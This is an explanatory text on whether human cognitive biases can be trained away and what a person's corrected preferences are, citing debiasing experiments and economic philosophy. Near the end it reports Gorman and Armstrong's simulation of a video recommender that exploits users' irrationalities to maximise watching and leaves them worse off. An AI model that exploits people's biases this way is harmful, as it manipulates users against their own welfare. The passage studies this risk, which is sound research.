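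Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, built a recommender for considered preferences and tried it on people. They first asked 898 participants how much they actually wanted to read each of 52 news articles, and how much they would ideally want to. From these answers they trained models to predict both kinds of preference. They then gave new participants an article chosen to match one or the other, or chosen at random. The comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two kinds of preference pointed to different articles:

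| | Matched to actual preferences | Matched to ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would pay per month for the service | $1.84 | $2.19 |

People clicked less on the articles that matched their ideals and enjoyed them less, but felt better off for having read them. If feeling better off is the right measure, a platform that judged the two systems by clicks would have kept the worse one.

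This recommender takes what people say they would ideally read as the neutral standard and predicts that directly, without fitting a planner or estimating a bias. This avoids having to separate the reward function from the bias, but it relies on people's answers being accurate. Someone who says they would ideally read about personal finance because it sounds responsible may also say, for the same reason, that reading about it left them better off. The higher willingness to pay is some evidence against this explanation, though participants only named a price and didn't have to pay it. Participants also had to read the recommended article even if they hadn't chosen it. On a real platform, most people shown an article matched to their ideals might have scrolled past it, since 60% of those shown one here declined it.

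## Can biases be removed from people?

Correcting a model of someone leaves the person as biased as before. The overconfident student acts as if starting now adds 10 percentage points to the chance of submitting on time, when it really adds 50, and will do the same with the next paper. Someone who wanted to help could try four things:

- *training*: teach the student about the planning fallacy and have them practise estimating from how long earlier papers took
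- *feedback and incentives*: tell the student after each decision how good it was, or pay them for accurate estimates
- *presentation*: print the average completion time next to the deadline
- *tools*: give the student a program that works out when to start.

Training, feedback and incentives are meant to change the student's own planner. If they work, the student's $g$ moves towards 0.5 and stays there after the help stops. A printed average or a scheduling program could produce the same early start without changing how the student estimates, so the old error may return the first time the student faces a deadline without that aid.

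### Games and videos

Early attempts to reduce biases through training had little success outside narrow specialities. Weather forecasters, for example, judge the chance of rain very accurately but are overconfident about general knowledge. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) tested whether a single session could do better. Participants either watched a 30-minute video or played a detective game for about an hour. The video and the game both explained three biases and ways to avoid them, such as considering alternative explanations. Players also made decisions that tended to bring out the biases, learned how biased their answers had been and solved practice problems.

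The first experiment covered the bias blind spot (believing one is less biased than others), confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes) and the fundamental attribution error (explaining behaviour by character when the situation caused it). The second covered anchoring, representativeness (judging how likely something is by how typical it seems) and projection (assuming others think and feel as one does).

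The first game reduced overall bias scores by 46% at once and 35% after two months. The second reduced them by 32% at once and 24% after three months. The videos achieved 19% and 26% at once, and about 20% at both follow-ups. The table shows how far scores for each bias fell, in standard deviations:

| Bias | Game, at once | Game, later | Video, at once | Video, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias blind spot | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
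| Attribution error | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Confirmation bias | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Anchoring | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Projection | 1.11 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Representativeness | 1.51 | 1.05 | 1.80 | 1.09 |

These are large effects, but everyone in the experiments received some training. Without an untrained group, we can't tell how much of the fall came from taking similar tests repeatedly. About a fifth of the participants also dropped out before the follow-up. The comparison between the game and the video is more reliable because participants were randomly assigned to one or the other. Overall, the game worked better.

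Knowing about a bias was not enough to prevent it. Immediately after training in the first experiment, people who had watched the video recognised the biases better than people who had played the game (69 points out of 100 against 59), but showed more bias themselves. *CogBias* (2026) cites evidence that anchoring persists even when people are warned about it.

The players also learned more than the answers to particular puzzles. Morewedge and colleagues measured confirmation bias with six kinds of problem, and the first game taught only three of them. Two months later, the players' scores had improved on the other three kinds too, by 0.65 standard deviations.

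### A test that nobody announced

People who have just learned about biases in a laboratory can guess what the next questions are for. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) avoided this problem in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*. Business students in Paris played the first game and, either before or after it, solved a case in one of their ordinary classes. The case was not on the syllabus, different staff ran it, and nobody mentioned any connection to the game.

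Each student played the head of a motor-racing team and had to decide whether to race on a cold day or withdraw at a considerable cost. The case is a disguised version of the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. One graph shows the temperatures at which engines failed, and taken alone it suggests no clear pattern. A student who already favours racing is likely to stop there, but students must compare it with a second graph, of the races without failures, to see that the engine is almost certain to fail in the cold.

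Of the 108 untrained students, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 trained ones. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* described this as a 29% reduction when it was printed in 2019, but the publisher's current abstract gives 19%, which fits the raw figures (13.4 points out of 72.2). The training seems to have changed the decision of about one student in seven, and most trained students still wrongly chose to race.

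Students picked their own training sessions, so the groups were not random, and the trained students scored higher on a test of reflective thinking. To check whether keener students had signed up earlier, Sellier and colleagues compared the 94 students who trained within three days before or after the case. Of those who trained before it, 48.0% chose to race, compared with 72.7% of those who trained after it. This makes self-selection a less likely explanation, although with so few students the true difference could be anywhere from 5 to 42 percentage points.

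The effect may also have lasted. Of the students who had trained six or seven weeks earlier, 63.2% chose to race, compared with 56.8% of those who had trained within 11 days. The difference could easily be chance, but with only 57 students in the earlier group, some fading is also possible. The researchers noted in PsyPost that this was a single field experiment and that others need to replicate it.

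### A month's income for the right answer

Economists have often suspected that biases would disappear if the stakes were high enough. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) tested this with 1,236 students in Nairobi by offering a bonus of either 130 shillings (about $1.30) or 13,000 shillings, more than the median student's monthly income.

One task was a short reflection test. A bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, the bat costs 100 shillings more than the ball, and participants have to work out the price of the ball. The answer that comes to mind is 10, but the correct one is 5. In another task, participants see four cards, marked 3, 8, green and brown, and choose which ones to turn over to check the claim that every even card is green on the back. The right answer is the 8 and the brown card, though many people turn over the green one.

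A third task tests whether people take account of how common something is. If 1% of women screened have breast cancer, and the test is positive for 80% of those who have it and 9.6% of those who don't, how likely is a woman with a positive result to have cancer? The answer is about 7.8%, and most people guess far too high. Enke and colleagues also gave the card and base-rate tasks in more familiar forms. These are the shares of correct answers:

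| Task | Standard bonus | Bonus 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection test | 38% | 48% |
| Cards, abstract | 19% | 14% |
| Cards, as a drinking-age rule | 59% | 62% |
| Base rates, as probabilities | 11% | 8% |
| Base rates, as frequencies | 25% | 33% |

Only the improvement on the reflection test was statistically significant. The data rule out gains of more than about 4 points on the two abstract tasks, but gains as large as 14 to 18 points remain possible on the familiar versions. The large bonus didn't reduce anchoring either. In the equation from the chocolate example, $w$, which measures the pull of an irrelevant number, was about 0.49 with the standard bonus and 0.51 with the large one.

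The students did try harder, taking about 40% longer over their answers. To see why this might not help, suppose someone thinks the wrong pair of cards has a 60% chance of being right and the correct pair 40%. With a bonus worth 1 point and $\beta = 1$, the log-odds of choosing the wrong pair are 0.2, so they choose it 55% of the time. With a bonus worth 100 points, the log-odds are 20, and they choose it almost every time. Higher stakes make a Boltzmann planner more consistent, but they reduce a systematic error only if the extra thinking changes what the person believes. In this experiment, an extra minute was associated with only about one more percentage point of correct answers.

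The reflection test is different because anyone who stops to check the obvious answer can see that it's wrong. Errors on this test may also be the easiest to train away. *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?* describes a short online exercise that improved scores on a similar test. People answer three trick questions, read explanations of the correct answers and write down what they have learned.

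### Changing the question

Rewording the card task in familiar terms improved accuracy far more than offering a month's income did. In the familiar version, each of the four cards shows what a person in a bar is drinking or how old they are, and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 18. The logic is the same as in the abstract version. Across all levels of pay, 57% of answers to the familiar version were correct, compared with 14% for the abstract one.

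The same students solved both versions, in random order, so the rewording gave them a problem on which they don't make the error but did not remove their tendency to make it. Putting the cancer question in frequencies works similarly, because the multiplication that people tend to get wrong is already done. Out of 1,000 women, 8 of the 10 with cancer test positive, and so do 95 of the 990 without it, so 8 of the 103 positive results are correct.

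Morewedge and colleagues give another example from fuel economy. Most people expect to save more fuel by replacing a 34-mpg car with a 50-mpg one than by replacing a 16-mpg car with a 20-mpg one. But over 100 miles, the first change saves 0.94 gallons and the second saves 1.25. Labels in gallons per 100 miles make this obvious, but they don't help the buyer with other misleading ratios.

Defaults can even rely on a bias. Morewedge and colleagues describe a study in which university employees were 36% more likely to get a flu shot if an email gave them an appointment they could cancel than if it gave them a link to book one. The default probably works because people tend to leave things as they are, so we should expect the same tendency to keep employees unvaccinated when the appointments stop.

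### Teaching people how to plan

To correct a person's planning directly, a teacher has to know how that person plans. Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, built a tutor that infers this while the person is still deciding. In their game, the player moves a spider from the centre of a web to its edge in three steps, collecting a reward at each. The rewards are hidden, and the player pays $1 to reveal one by clicking on it. The clicks show what the player considers, and in what order, before making a move. An observer of pedestrians or drivers usually sees only their moves, which are much less direct evidence of how they plan.

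The first reward is between −4 and 4 dollars, the second between −8 and 8, and the third is −48, −24, 24 or 48. Looking at nearby rewards first is therefore a short-sighted way to plan. To find the best way, Callaway and colleagues treat planning itself as a series of decisions. The state is what the player currently believes, $b$, and the actions are the possible clicks, plus the option to stop and move. The value of a planning step $c$ is

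$$Q(b,c) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(b,c,b') + \max_{c'} Q(b',c')\,\big]$$

where $b'$ is what the player will believe after the step, and $r$ is the cost of a click or, on stopping, the expected reward from the chosen path. The computer starts from situations in which there is nothing left to reveal and works backwards.

A smaller version shows the calculation. Suppose there are only two paths, and only the final rewards matter. The player has revealed one of them:

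| First reward revealed | Value of moving now | Value of revealing the second | Better step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 48 | 47 | Move |
| 24 | 24 | 29 | Reveal |
| −24 | 0 | 5 | Reveal |
| −48 | 0 | −1 | Move |

In the bottom two rows, a player who moves takes the other path, which is worth 0 on average. In the second row, revealing the other reward gives a one-in-four chance of finding 48 instead of 24, so revealing it is worth $0.75 \times 24 + 0.25 \times 48 - 1 = 29$. The best values in the four rows average 20.5, so the first click is worth 19.5 after its cost, compared with 0 for moving blindly.

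In the full game, the best strategy is to look at the final rewards first and go straight for a 48 as soon as one appears, without checking what lies on the way. This strategy already takes the effort of thinking into account, so the tutor doesn't require people to calculate everything.

After each click, the tutor computes how much worse it was than the best available step:

$$\text{loss}(b,c) = \max_{c'} Q(b,c') - Q(b,c)$$

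In the small version, someone who finds 24 and moves at once has a loss of 5, and someone who keeps looking after finding 48 has a loss of 1. The tutor makes the player wait for a time based on the loss and highlights what they should have clicked.

Callaway and colleagues compared this with feedback on the moves alone and with practice without feedback. On their scale, 0 is the score for choosing a path at random and 100 is the score of the best strategy, or a close approximation to it:

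| Test after training | Feedback on planning | Feedback on moves | Practice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same game | 94.4 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
| A five-step flight-planning game | 74.6 | 57.0 | 57.5 |
| The flight game, a day later | 81.2 | 49.0 | 57.6 |
| Planning a road trip | 52.2 | 48.8 | 43.9 |

The tutor changed how people planned. In the same game, its students looked at a final reward first in 97.7% of rounds, compared with 66.1% for people who only practised, and this difference accounted for the whole gain in score. A second tutor, for a game in which near and distant rewards were equally large, also beat practice alone, by 77.2 to 59.0.

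The road trip was a harder test of transfer. People looked up hotel prices for a trip that had to end in a city with an airport. Prices varied most in those cities, so it was again best to start from the end. The tutor's students did this only 46.3% of the time, against 39.4% for those who had only practised. The tutor's students also did it more often than people who had received feedback on their moves, but that difference could be due to chance. Callaway and colleagues expect even less transfer in everyday life, because both tasks were part of the same online experiment, which made it easier for participants to guess that they were related.

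Neither the delays nor the highlighted clicks had a significant effect alone, and only the combination beat practice without feedback. Other ways of showing people the strategy may still work. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) cites a finding that videos of the best sequence of clicks taught people as well as immediate feedback did.

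In a further experiment, people kept using the new strategy in a game where it was not especially good. The tutor had taught them a different heuristic, but not when to use it, and Callaway and colleagues think this problem needs solving before anyone uses such tutors outside the laboratory.

### Leaving the thinking to a program

*Discovering the curriculum with AI* (2024) applies the same approach to a more realistic problem, based on a financial institution's choice among five projects. The player can pay for up to five expert ratings. The best strategy is to ask the most reliable expert about the most important criterion, get a second opinion if the rating is perfect, and otherwise try another project. After ten practice rounds with the tutor, people made a correct first request 56% of the time, compared with 33% for people who had practised without it. But when they should have sought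 a second opinion, they did so only 11% of the time, compared with 7% for those who had practised without the tutor.

Trained participants scored 0.33 on average and untrained ones −0.02, where 0 is the score for asking at random. The program that had found the strategy scored 1.17 on the same problems. If the only aim were to choose good projects, letting the program choose would be better. The case for training is that managers are unlikely to hand over such decisions and often find formal procedures too tedious to follow.

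AI assistants make it easier to hand over part of a decision. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (August 2026), participants chose a pension portfolio, saw one recommended by a version of GPT-4, with or without reasons, and could then revise their own. The experiment measures how much people follow advice. To learn whether the advice improved their judgement, we would have to see them choose again without it.

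The assistant may also have biases. People tend to prefer things as they are, and *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) reports that some studies find the same preference in language models while others find the opposite. Someone who relied on such a model could replace their own bias with the model's.

An assistant could instead act as a teacher. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes an exploratory trial in UK classrooms. Help from LearnLM, a Google model, probably prepared students for the next topic better than help from human tutors alone (93.6% probability). The students were learning school subjects, so the trial only suggests that similar tutoring might work for biases.

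### How much lasts, and where

The systematic review *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* sets a useful standard. An effect counts as lasting if it is still there at least two weeks after the training. It counts as transfer if it appears in real behaviour, on problems of a different kind from those in the training, when people don't know they are being measured. The racing case meets both conditions, but the planning tutor's results meet neither, because the longest delay was a day and everyone knew they were in an experiment.

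The average effect of training is smaller than the results of the detective games suggest. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) combined 41 randomised trials with students and found an improvement of 0.26 standard deviations over control groups (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39). That would make the average trained student less biased than about 60% of untrained ones. This may be an overestimate, because every trial had an unclear or high risk of flaws in its design, and there were some signs that failed trials had gone unpublished.

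The meta-analysis also found that representativeness was hard to overcome, although it had fallen more than any other bias in the experiments with games and videos. Those experiments had no untrained group, which may explain part of the conflict. Training that covered a range of biases helped most, according to a statement from the University of Queensland (2025), where some of the researchers work.

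The best evidence of a lasting reduction is for confirmation bias, which fell for about two months on tests and perhaps six or seven weeks in a real class. Anchoring fell for three months after training, but only on tests that people knew they were taking. Practice made people's planning much less short-sighted in similar games, but helped much less elsewhere. Changing the question reduced errors in abstract logic and base rates much more than raising the stakes did.

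Even a good result would leave much of a bias in place. Suppose a course removed a third of the student's error about the odds, roughly the reduction measured on the first game's own scales after two months. Then $g$ would rise from 0.1 to 0.23, and the student would wait for 42% of papers instead of 73%. A student who knew the true odds would wait for 5%.

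## Is what remains after a bias is removed what the person wants?

If a better course completely removed the student's overconfidence, most people would accept that the student's new choices reflected what they had wanted before. The course would have changed only the student's belief about the odds, and the new belief would be true. Many other biases can't be corrected by substituting a true value, and it is less clear what remains when they are removed.

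The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler give the best-known answer in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (2003). They call a decision inferior if the person would change it if they had "complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities, and no lack of willpower". On this view, people really want what they would choose under those conditions. One of their examples is a cafeteria whose customers take more of the dishes that come early in the line. The director has to put something first, and Sunstein and Thaler think it should be whatever would make customers best off. Every dish stays on the menu, so customers can still take something else.

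### A rational agent inside the person

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) imagine two customers in this cafeteria. Joe takes the cake or the fruit, whichever is in front. SuperReasoner has Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and every published fact in his memory, but is otherwise exactly like Joe. They ask whether SuperReasoner's choice would still depend on which item is in front.

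Some invented numbers show why it might. The cake scores 6 for enjoyment and 2 for health, and the fruit scores 3 and 6. If Joe gives enjoyment a weight of $a$ and health a weight of $1-a$, he prefers the cake when

$$6a + 2(1-a) > 3a + 6(1-a), \quad \text{so} \quad a > 0.57.$$

With the cake in front of him, Joe thinks more about enjoyment, so $a = 0.6$ and the cake scores higher, 4.4 to 4.2. With the fruit in front of him, $a = 0.5$ and the fruit scores higher, 4.5 to 4. Complete information would make the four scores exact, and perfect self-control would make SuperReasoner act on the result, but neither would determine what $a$ should be. If he has no settled view of how much enjoyment is worth compared with health, he can take whichever is in front of him without making an error of reasoning.

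The ideal conditions therefore give a single answer only if some part of Joe already knows the right weight. Infante and colleagues call this part the *inner rational agent* and object that there is no psychological evidence for it. Psychologists can explain both of Joe's choices by how position affects attention and attention affects the weights, whether or not either weight is correct.

We can't assume that system 2 is the missing agent, with a complete and consistent set of preferences of its own, though some researchers treat its wants as the person's real ones. Infante and colleagues point out that system 2 is thought to have evolved later than system 1 and may mainly support it.

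The objection applies when a choice depends on how someone balances several things they care about, but it does not apply to every bias. Infante and colleagues accept that a household has made a mistake if it pays more than it needs to for the same energy, since nearly everyone would rather pay less. The student's false odds are a similar case.

### Can we do without the inner agent?

The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that we can sometimes tell what matters most to Joe without supposing there is a second reasoner inside him. In Hausman's view, if Joe cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his sugar binges, he prefers fruit. Infante and colleagues answer in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016) that the regret also depends on the situation. Joe regrets the cake when he isn't hungry and is looking at his waistline in a mirror. But if he found at the cafeteria that he had too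 little money for the cake, he might regret having to eat the fruit. We could ask him which of these situations shows his true self, but his answer might depend on where he was when we asked.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends the search for corrected preferences by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how someone reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their preferences fit together. If correcting preferences only means making them fit together, it doesn't require finding a perfect reasoner inside Joe. This seems to answer the psychological objection, but consistency alone doesn't determine whether Joe's corrected preference is for cake or fruit, since he would be equally consistent if he always took either one.

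*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a rule that ranks options by a person's choices, without reference to hidden preferences. Under this rule, one option is better for a person than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If changing only a circumstance of the choice, such as the order of the dishes, reverses what the person chooses, the rule leaves the two options unranked.

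Suppose the cafeteria also sells a stale sandwich, which Joe never takes. By this rule, the cake and the fruit are both better for him than the sandwich, but neither is better than the other. The rule can also give a range. In an experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, students choosing between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already had the mug wanted $7.12 to give it up. For someone with both values, the mug is better than any sum below $3.12 and worse than any sum above $7.12, and the rule does not rank it against the sums in between.

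To narrow such ranges, Bernheim and Rangel would ignore a choice if there is independent evidence that the person misunderstood the options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look only to the left, where traffic comes from at home, and step in front of a car. Nobody concludes that these visitors wanted to be hit. The evidence could come from a brain scan, a test of what the person knew or the person's own report. If an eye-tracker showed that Joe never saw the fruit when it was behind the cake, we could ignore the choice he made then. The rule would then favour fruit, based on the choice he made when the fruit was in front.

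So the two approaches agree if Joe didn't see the fruit. If he saw it but thought less about his health because the cake was closer, the answer that the ideal-conditions view relies on may not exist, and the rule gives an answer only if we count his inattention to his health as a misunderstanding. An eye-tracker can show whether Joe saw the fruit, but not how much weight he should have given his health.

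We could also ask Joe which of his choices should count. Bernheim and Rangel reject this because his answer would be one more choice, made in a particular situation. If it conflicted with the others, we would need another choice to decide whether to trust it, and so on without end.

### When it is sensible to stop thinking

Unlimited thought is an odd standard for people with limited time. Checking every combination of 30 yes-or-no facts would mean going through more than a billion cases. In *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) therefore judge people against the best use of limited time, and argue that anchoring can meet that standard.

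In their account, a person starts from some number and adjusts it until further adjustment is no longer worth the time. For example, Americans who have to estimate the boiling point of water on Mount Everest often start from 212°F, the boiling point at sea level, and lower it because the air is thinner. Say that the right answer is 160°F and that each adjustment halves the remaining error. If each degree of error costs $c$ points and each adjustment costs $t$ points, the total cost of stopping after $n$ adjustments is

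$$c \times \frac{52}{2^n} + t \times n$$

This is a simplified version of the trade-off, with invented numbers:

| Adjustments | Degrees too high | Ordinary case ($c=1$, $t=5$) | In a hurry ($c=1$, $t=10$) | Accuracy matters more ($c=4$, $t=5$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52 | 52 | 52 | 208 |
| 1 | 26 | 31 | 36 | 109 |
| 2 | 13 | 23 | **33** | 62 |
| 3 | 6.5 | **21.5** | 36.5 | 41 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 23.3 | 43.3 | 33 |
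| 5 | 1.6 | 26.6 | 51.6 | **31.5** |
| 6 | 0.8 | 30.8 | 60.8 | 33.3 |

In the ordinary case, it is best to stop after three adjustments and answer 166.5°F. Someone in a hurry should stop after two and say 173°F, and someone who needs to be accurate should make five and say 161.6°F. All three answers are too high, but each is the best use of that person's time. (A real person doesn't know how large the error is, so they can only choose a number of adjustments that works well on average.)

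Lieder and colleagues report that their model explains ten known findings about anchoring. Several are what we would expect from the table. People adjust less when they are short of time, have something else on their minds or have been drinking. Paying them for accuracy makes them adjust more from starting points they came up with themselves.

Payment usually has no effect when an experimenter supplies the anchor, and even a month's income did not reduce anchoring among the students in Nairobi. Lieder and colleagues cite experiments from 2010 that suggest this is because payment leads people to adjust more only if they know which direction to go. Someone who doesn't know whether the answer is above or below the anchor has little reason to expect that adjusting further will bring them closer.

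The model explains many findings with one trade-off, which counts in its favour. However, researchers had already published these findings, so explaining them is a weaker test than predicting new ones, and another model might explain them too. The model also explains why people stop adjusting better than it explains why they start from an irrelevant number. Lieder and colleagues suggest that in ordinary conversation, if someone asks whether a quantity is more or less than 65, the number is probably a clue. That gives people a good reason to start from 65, but not from their own social security number.

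In a model, an observer can remove this bias by setting the cost of adjusting to zero, which gives 160°F. That is the right correction if the aim is to find out what the person was trying to estimate. But advising someone whose time stays limited to "keep adjusting" would be harmful. In the ordinary case, making six adjustments would raise their total cost from 21.5 to 30.8. Giving them a closer starting point would be better, and giving them a table of boiling points would be better still. If they started from 168°F, for example, they would do best not to adjust at all, at a cost of 8.

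The price of a bottle of wine is different because there may be no right answer to adjust towards. If a student has only a range of acceptable prices, as Ariely and colleagues suggest, more time might just let the student settle on one.

### Simple rules and scarce data

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer defends heuristics on other grounds. Even if thinking took no time or effort, a simple rule that ignores information can predict better than a complex method when data are scarce, because the complex method has more parameters to estimate.

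Suppose a student's papers take 45 days on average, with a standard deviation of 15 days, in a department where the average is 50. A simple rule is to ignore the student's own record and expect 50 days. This always overestimates the student's average by 5 days, a squared error of 25. Averaging the student's last $n$ papers instead has no systematic error, but its expected squared error is $15^2/n$, which is 75 after three papers, 25 after nine and 9 after twenty-five.

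The simple rule is therefore better until the student has written nine papers, despite its systematic error. A student who kept separate averages for three kinds of paper would need nine of each kind to do as well as the simple rule, if the true average for each kind is also 5 days from the department's. Dropping the rule too early or too late would make the student's predictions worse. An observer can't tell whether the rule is worth removing without knowing how much data the student has.

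*When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* makes the related point that people who violate a rational norm in a contrived experiment will not necessarily do badly in real life. This is a good reason not to correct every laboratory bias, but some biases do cause real problems, as the psychology students found with their theses.

### Inconsistencies that people stand by

If no outside standard settles what counts as a mistake, perhaps people can judge their own choices. Many people choose $500,000 for certain over a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing, and also choose a 10% chance of $2.5 million over an 11% chance of $500,000.

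This combination is inconsistent with expected utility theory, because the second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $500,000 removed from both options. But the theory doesn't determine which of the two choices the person should change.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people which rules of consistent choice they wanted to follow, then had them choose between lotteries and showed them any choices that broke the rules they had adopted. People adopted the standard rules 85% of the time, compared with 10% for the opposite rules. Many then changed their choices to fit the rules, which suggests they saw the violations as mistakes.

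That conclusion may hold only for some rules. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) analysed the same data one rule at a time. They found robust evidence for two of the six rules, which say that preferences should not be circular and that irrelevant alternatives should not affect a choice. Their own experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for irrelevant alternatives, though with smaller effects. They suggest that people may not have noticed they were breaking the other four rules, so failing to correct a choice doesn't always mean standing by it.

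Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, used lotteries in which people might have a reason to break the rules. In this one, a random draw decides which column pays out:

| Probability | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery B | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Lotteries A and B each offer a 20% chance of €30, but A also has a 42% chance of €9 and B only 38%. A is therefore worth 36 cents more on average, which makes it the better choice under a standard rule. However, someone who takes A has a 20% chance of winning nothing and seeing that B would have paid €30. A person who would hate that might sensibly choose B, giving up 36 cents on average to avoid it.

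Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person later corrected it and endorsed the rule, and as intentional if they kept their choice and rejected the rule. About 70% of the violations that clearly fitted one description were intentional. Nearly half of the participants could be classified, of whom 24% broke no rules, 24% made only mistakes and 52% intentionally broke at least one rule. For rules like the one in the example, intentional violations did not significantly outnumber mistakes. The 70% figure is probably not a general rate, since the researchers chose lotteries likely to provoke regret. But making these people consistent would sometimes mean overruling a choice they understand and still want.

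How researchers ask the question may affect the answer. Herweg and colleagues left out the opposite rules because these were implausible and may have made the standard rules look more attractive. Armstrong, among others, has raised the wider problem that judgements of irrationality vary with a person's culture and with question order. Two reasonable ways of asking for a preference can also give conflicting answers. Infante and colleagues note that people sometimes choose one option over another but name a higher price for the one they rejected. More reflection may not resolve such conflicts, as with the philosopher who kept changing their mind about heroin.

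### A recommender that knows people's weaknesses

An observer who learns someone's biases can use that knowledge to help or exploit the person. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) concludes that it is more dangerous for an AI system to know people's irrationalities than their values.

They simulated a recommender that picks one of 1,000 new videos each day, with the sole aim of getting the user to watch it to the end. Each video has five features that may match the user's preferences, such as genre, and five that may exploit irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. If $\Delta_R$ is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and $\Delta_p$ is the same for irrationalities, the probability that the user watches the whole video is

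$$e^{-\Delta_R^2 - \Delta_p^2}$$

Watching is worth $10 - 100\Delta_R^2$ points to the user, and doing something else is worth 0. A cliffhanger can therefore make the user more likely to watch but can't make the video any better.

A recommender that knew everything about the user got them to watch 77% of the time and left them about 2.4 points a day worse off. One that always picked the best match for the user's preferences succeeded only 46% of the time, but left them about 3 points better off. We can roughly check the loss of 2.4. A 77% chance of watching means the two squared distances add up to about 0.26, and since the formula treats them alike, each is about 0.13. A watched video is then worth 10 − 13.1 = −3.1 points, and 77% of −3.1 is −2.4.

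Gorman and Armstrong also tried recommenders that started with only half of this knowledge. The recommender that knew only the user's preferences was as good at getting videos watched as the one that knew only their irrationalities, but it did less harm. This difference faded as each recommender learned the rest from what the user watched, and the user's results moved towards the same loss of 2.4 points. The model therefore supports the conclusion about danger mainly for the period before the system has learned both.

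The conclusion also depends on the model's assumptions. The recommender's goal doesn't include the user's welfare. The features are already sorted into preferences and irrationalities, but an observer of real people can't assume that sorting. A real person may enjoy or resent a cliffhanger, but in the model it has neither positive nor negative value.

The size of the harm depends on what else the user could be doing. If the alternatives were worse, so that every watched video was worth 10 points more by comparison, the first recommender's result would rise by 7.7 points and the second's by 4.6:

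| Value of a perfect match | Recommender that maximises watching | Recommender that picks the best match |
|---|---|---|
| 10, as in the model | −2.4 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 5.3 | 7.6 |
| 30 | 13.0 | 12.2 |

In the last row, the recommender that exploits irrationalities is slightly better for the user, because the user often doesn't watch the best match. Recommending the documentary had the same problem, since the viewer would gamble instead, and the platform could avoid this only by taking temptation into account. So information about people's irrationalities makes a system more dangerous if its goal is wrong, but can make it more helpful if its goal is right. Gorman and Armstrong are concerned with systems whose goals are wrong, including those that developers are still trying to correct.

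They recommend teaching such systems people's values directly instead of inferring them from behaviour and known biases. This could reduce the danger, but we would still need to understand biases, because people's ratings and answers about their values can be biased too.

### Who should decide?

Acting on a corrected preference can mean overruling what someone chose, and critics call this paternalism. Sunstein and Thaler accept the word but reply that a cafeteria director, who has to put the food in some order, can't avoid influencing customers. A random order would influence them too, and the director can't give them what they would have chosen anyway if their choice depends on the order. Sunstein and Thaler add that nobody is forcing the customers to do anything.

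The first reply is right about the cafeteria, but it makes the ideal-conditions view harder to defend. Infante and colleagues point out that Sunstein and Thaler call influence unavoidable because customers' preferences depend on the display, yet the director can make customers better off by their own standards only if they have preferences that don't depend on it. If Joe has no such preferences, the director may still have to put the fruit first, but would be acting on the director's own view of what is good for Joe.

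The freedom to choose something else also protects some people better than others. When employers enrol workers in a pension plan automatically, many more workers save, although anyone can leave. As with the flu appointments, the default probably works through inertia, which will also keep some workers in the plan who would rather have the money now. According to Infante and colleagues, Hausman and the philosopher Brynn Welch object that using tendencies like inertia reduces people's control over their own choices in a way that rational persuasion does not.

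Sugden (2021) would put people's opportunities before their welfare. On this view, a good cafeteria offers both cake and fruit, and nobody has to discover which one Joe really wants. This avoids assuming an inner agent, but it gives the director little help in ordering the dishes. It also seems too weak a standard for an app that offers thousands of videos and is hard to stop using. *On the possibility of an anti-paternalist behavioural welfare economics* (2021) argues that Bernheim and Rangel's approach survives Sugden's criticisms, so we may be able to respect people's choices and still judge their welfare.

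Bernheim and Rangel do allow paternalism when nearly all of a person's choices are suspect, as with severe dementia or very young children. They suggest relying instead on the choices of similar people whose judgement is sound. For most adults, they would overrule a choice only if there was evidence of a misunderstanding and the person's other choices contradicted that choice.

An observer who suspects that a person holds a false belief can often tell them the truth instead of overruling them. Suppose we tell the student the real odds. If the student believes us and then waits for only 5% of papers, the free weeks are worth 2 points to them. If they believe us and still wait for 73%, the free weeks are worth 6 points, and we would have been wrong to make them start early.
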